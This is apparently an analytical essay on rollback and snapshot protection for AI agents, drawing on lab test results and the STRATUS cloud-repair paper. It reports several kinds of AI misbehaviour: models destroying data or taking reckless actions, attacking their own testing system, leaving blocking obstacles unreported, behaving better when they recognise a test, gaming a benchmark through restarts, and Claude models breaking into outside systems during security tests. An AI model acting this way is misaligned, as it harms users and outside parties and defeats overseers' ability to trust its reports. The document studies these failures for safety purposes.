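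Astra's improvement was smaller in settings closer to ordinary use. In an artificial test that tempted the models to attack their own testing system, the rate fell from 55.4% for Sol to zero for Astra. In the workplace tests with the usual confirmation policy, it fell from 8.0% to 3.0%. When the two models continued employees' coding sessions, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for seriously unwanted behaviour, close to the halving in the illustrative calculation. OpenAI warns that finding no failures in a test does not show that a model is reliable elsewhere, partly because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested.

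OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two other tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Such omissions would make undo less useful, because a user who isn't told that a file is missing has less reason to restore it.

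### Anthropic's results

Published accounts of Anthropic's models also report both progress and remaining failures. *Overview*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, puts that model's rate of destructive actions at 0.8%, down from 25% two generations earlier. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports a 0.3% rate of attempted destructive behaviour in a test based on real use. Both figures are second-hand and probably come from different tests, so the difference between them is not evidence of progress.

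Anthropic wrote in the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions, and that its behaviour in tests was slightly worse overall than Mythos Preview's. In the later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents during security tests.

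Training has made some models at both companies more careful, but a newer model is not always more careful than the one before it. A user who relies on carefulness alone therefore has to check it again after every upgrade, whereas a snapshot schedule stays the same.

### STRATUS: undo for agents that repair cloud services

The best direct comparison of an agent with and without undo comes from Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, a paper presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. STRATUS is a group of agents that repairs faults in cloud services. Its main rule is that a failed repair must leave the service no worse than before. To apply this, STRATUS calculates how badly the service is doing:

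```
severity = w1 × alerts + w2 × broken service guarantees + w3 × unhealthy machines
```

The weights *w1*, *w2* and *w3* are positive numbers, and a complete crash counts as infinite severity. Each attempted repair works as follows:

1. STRATUS records the service's current state and severity.
2. The repair agent runs up to 20 commands, while no other agent may change anything.
3. STRATUS calculates the severity again. If the service has crashed or its severity has risen, a separate undo agent reverses the commands, newest first. Otherwise, STRATUS keeps the changes.

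The service may get worse during a repair. In one of the paper's examples, an upgrade raises the severity from 15 to 22 before reducing it to 11, and STRATUS keeps the result. In another, a bad software version raises the severity from 15 to 30, and STRATUS returns it to 15. No attempt can end at a higher severity than it began, so a series of attempts cannot either. This guarantee depends on undo restoring the old state exactly, so STRATUS rejects commands it cannot reverse or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

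Chen and colleagues tested three versions on 13 simulated faults, using OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Version | Faults repaired | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo a failed repair, then try again | 9 of 13 | 812 s | $0.88 |
| Try again without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 s | $0.93 |
| Try once | 2 of 13 | 73 s | $0.16 |

Retrying helped very little unless STRATUS first undid the failed attempt. The sample was only 13 faults, and GPT-4o is now an old model. A newer model might repair more faults on the first attempt and gain less from undo. STRATUS also repaired half of the 18 faults in a second benchmark, but in eight cases it exploited the fact that restarting part of the service removed the simulated fault. A restart might not fix a real fault.

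These results measure how many repairs succeeded, not how much harm undo prevented. The severity formula does not count lost data, so STRATUS could accept a repair that cleared the alerts by removing customer records. As with `clean.sh`, the old state would be recoverable, but nothing would trigger the recovery.

### Whether undo makes people careless

People sometimes respond to a safety measure by taking more risks, which economists call risk compensation. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car-safety rules had not reduced road deaths, because drivers had responded by driving less carefully. But in 2003 Cohen and Einav found that American seat-belt laws saved lives, with no significant sign that drivers compensated.

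Driving is only a loose comparison, because a crash can injure a driver even with a seat belt, while a developer with good snapshots may lose only a few minutes. Some extra carelessness would then be reasonable. If undo made people ten times as careless about the actions it covers, but no more careless about the rest, the expected loss in the first example above would rise from $4.03 to $4.30 per task, still less than half the loss without undo.

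Carelessness is much more harmful when undo does not cover the action. A user who stops reading permission requests because the project's files are safe may also approve a request to delete a cloud volume. Misleading names, such as Claude Code's "checkpoint", add to this risk.

A harness can reduce the problem by asking permission only for actions it cannot undo, as YoloFS partly does. Users might read requests more carefully if there were fewer of them. The habits of experienced Claude Code users suggest that people can stop approving each action and still supervise the agent, but those habits don't show what happens when a harness adds undo.

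### Whether training with resets makes agents careless

Agents could develop a similar habit during training. In reinforcement learning, an agent usually starts each attempt in a fresh copy of the environment. If it deletes a folder unrelated to the task but passes the tests, it still receives full marks, and the folder is back for the next attempt. After many such attempts, the agent might treat a real project the same way.

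An agent may also act recklessly because it believes its surroundings are not real. OpenAI notes that carelessness in a test may come from a model mistakenly thinking it is in a toy environment. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models entered outside systems without authorisation during security tests. The instructions described an exercise without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model kept describing its surroundings as a simulation despite strong evidence against this. Another recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway because it assumed the exercise allowed it.

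The incidents do not show that training with resets causes recklessness. Anthropic investigated the first model's biased reasoning and found no definitive root cause. Similar reasoning appeared in some training sessions but did not become more common as training continued, which is some evidence that training did not reward it. More training aimed at good behaviour reduced such reasoning.

If resets teach an agent bad habits, the developer can keep the resets and change the scoring. A program can compare the environment before and after each attempt and deduct points for any damage outside the task. Snapshots make this comparison easier. OpenAI's test with planted user data scores agents in much the same way. The agent then learns that deleting an unrelated folder counts against it, even though the folder will be restored for the next attempt.

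A harness can also take snapshots without telling the agent. The agent would then have no new reason to be careless, but it could not roll back its own mistakes. Agents often did roll back their mistakes in the 11-task test of YoloFS, but that test could not measure carelessness because every command in it was destructive. A better experiment would give the same agent the same varied tasks, mention undo in half of the runs, and count harmful actions before any rollback.

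### Trying more and judging the results

Reversible environments let agents attempt things that would otherwise be too risky. Because STRATUS could undo a failed repair, it could try repairs that might not work. But more attempts create more chances to do harm. With GPT-4o, STRATUS took an average of 46 steps per fault, while the benchmark's own agent took 22 with the same model. If every step carried the same risk, the extra steps alone would make harm about 2.1 times as likely per task, close to the 2.5 times at which undo stops being worthwhile in the first example. STRATUS also repaired 50% more faults, so its users would get some benefit in return for the added risk.

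A retry is not always the best response to a failure. *Tracking State Footprints* leaves open when a system should roll an agent back and when it should let the agent repair its partial work. If 19 of an agent's 20 edits are correct, fixing the remaining one takes less work than redoing all 20, provided the agent can tell which one is wrong.

Staging also lets people judge an agent by what it did rather than by a description such as "delete the old mirror". Each change a reviewer rejects is an example of a real mistake, which a developer could use to train a more careful agent or to estimate *p* for ordinary work.

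Such examples avoid one weakness of tests, which is that an agent that recognises a test may behave better there than it does for users. Staged changes are part of the user's real work and take effect if the user accepts them. For those changes, it matters less whether the agent thought it was being tested, because the user can reject a bad deletion either way.
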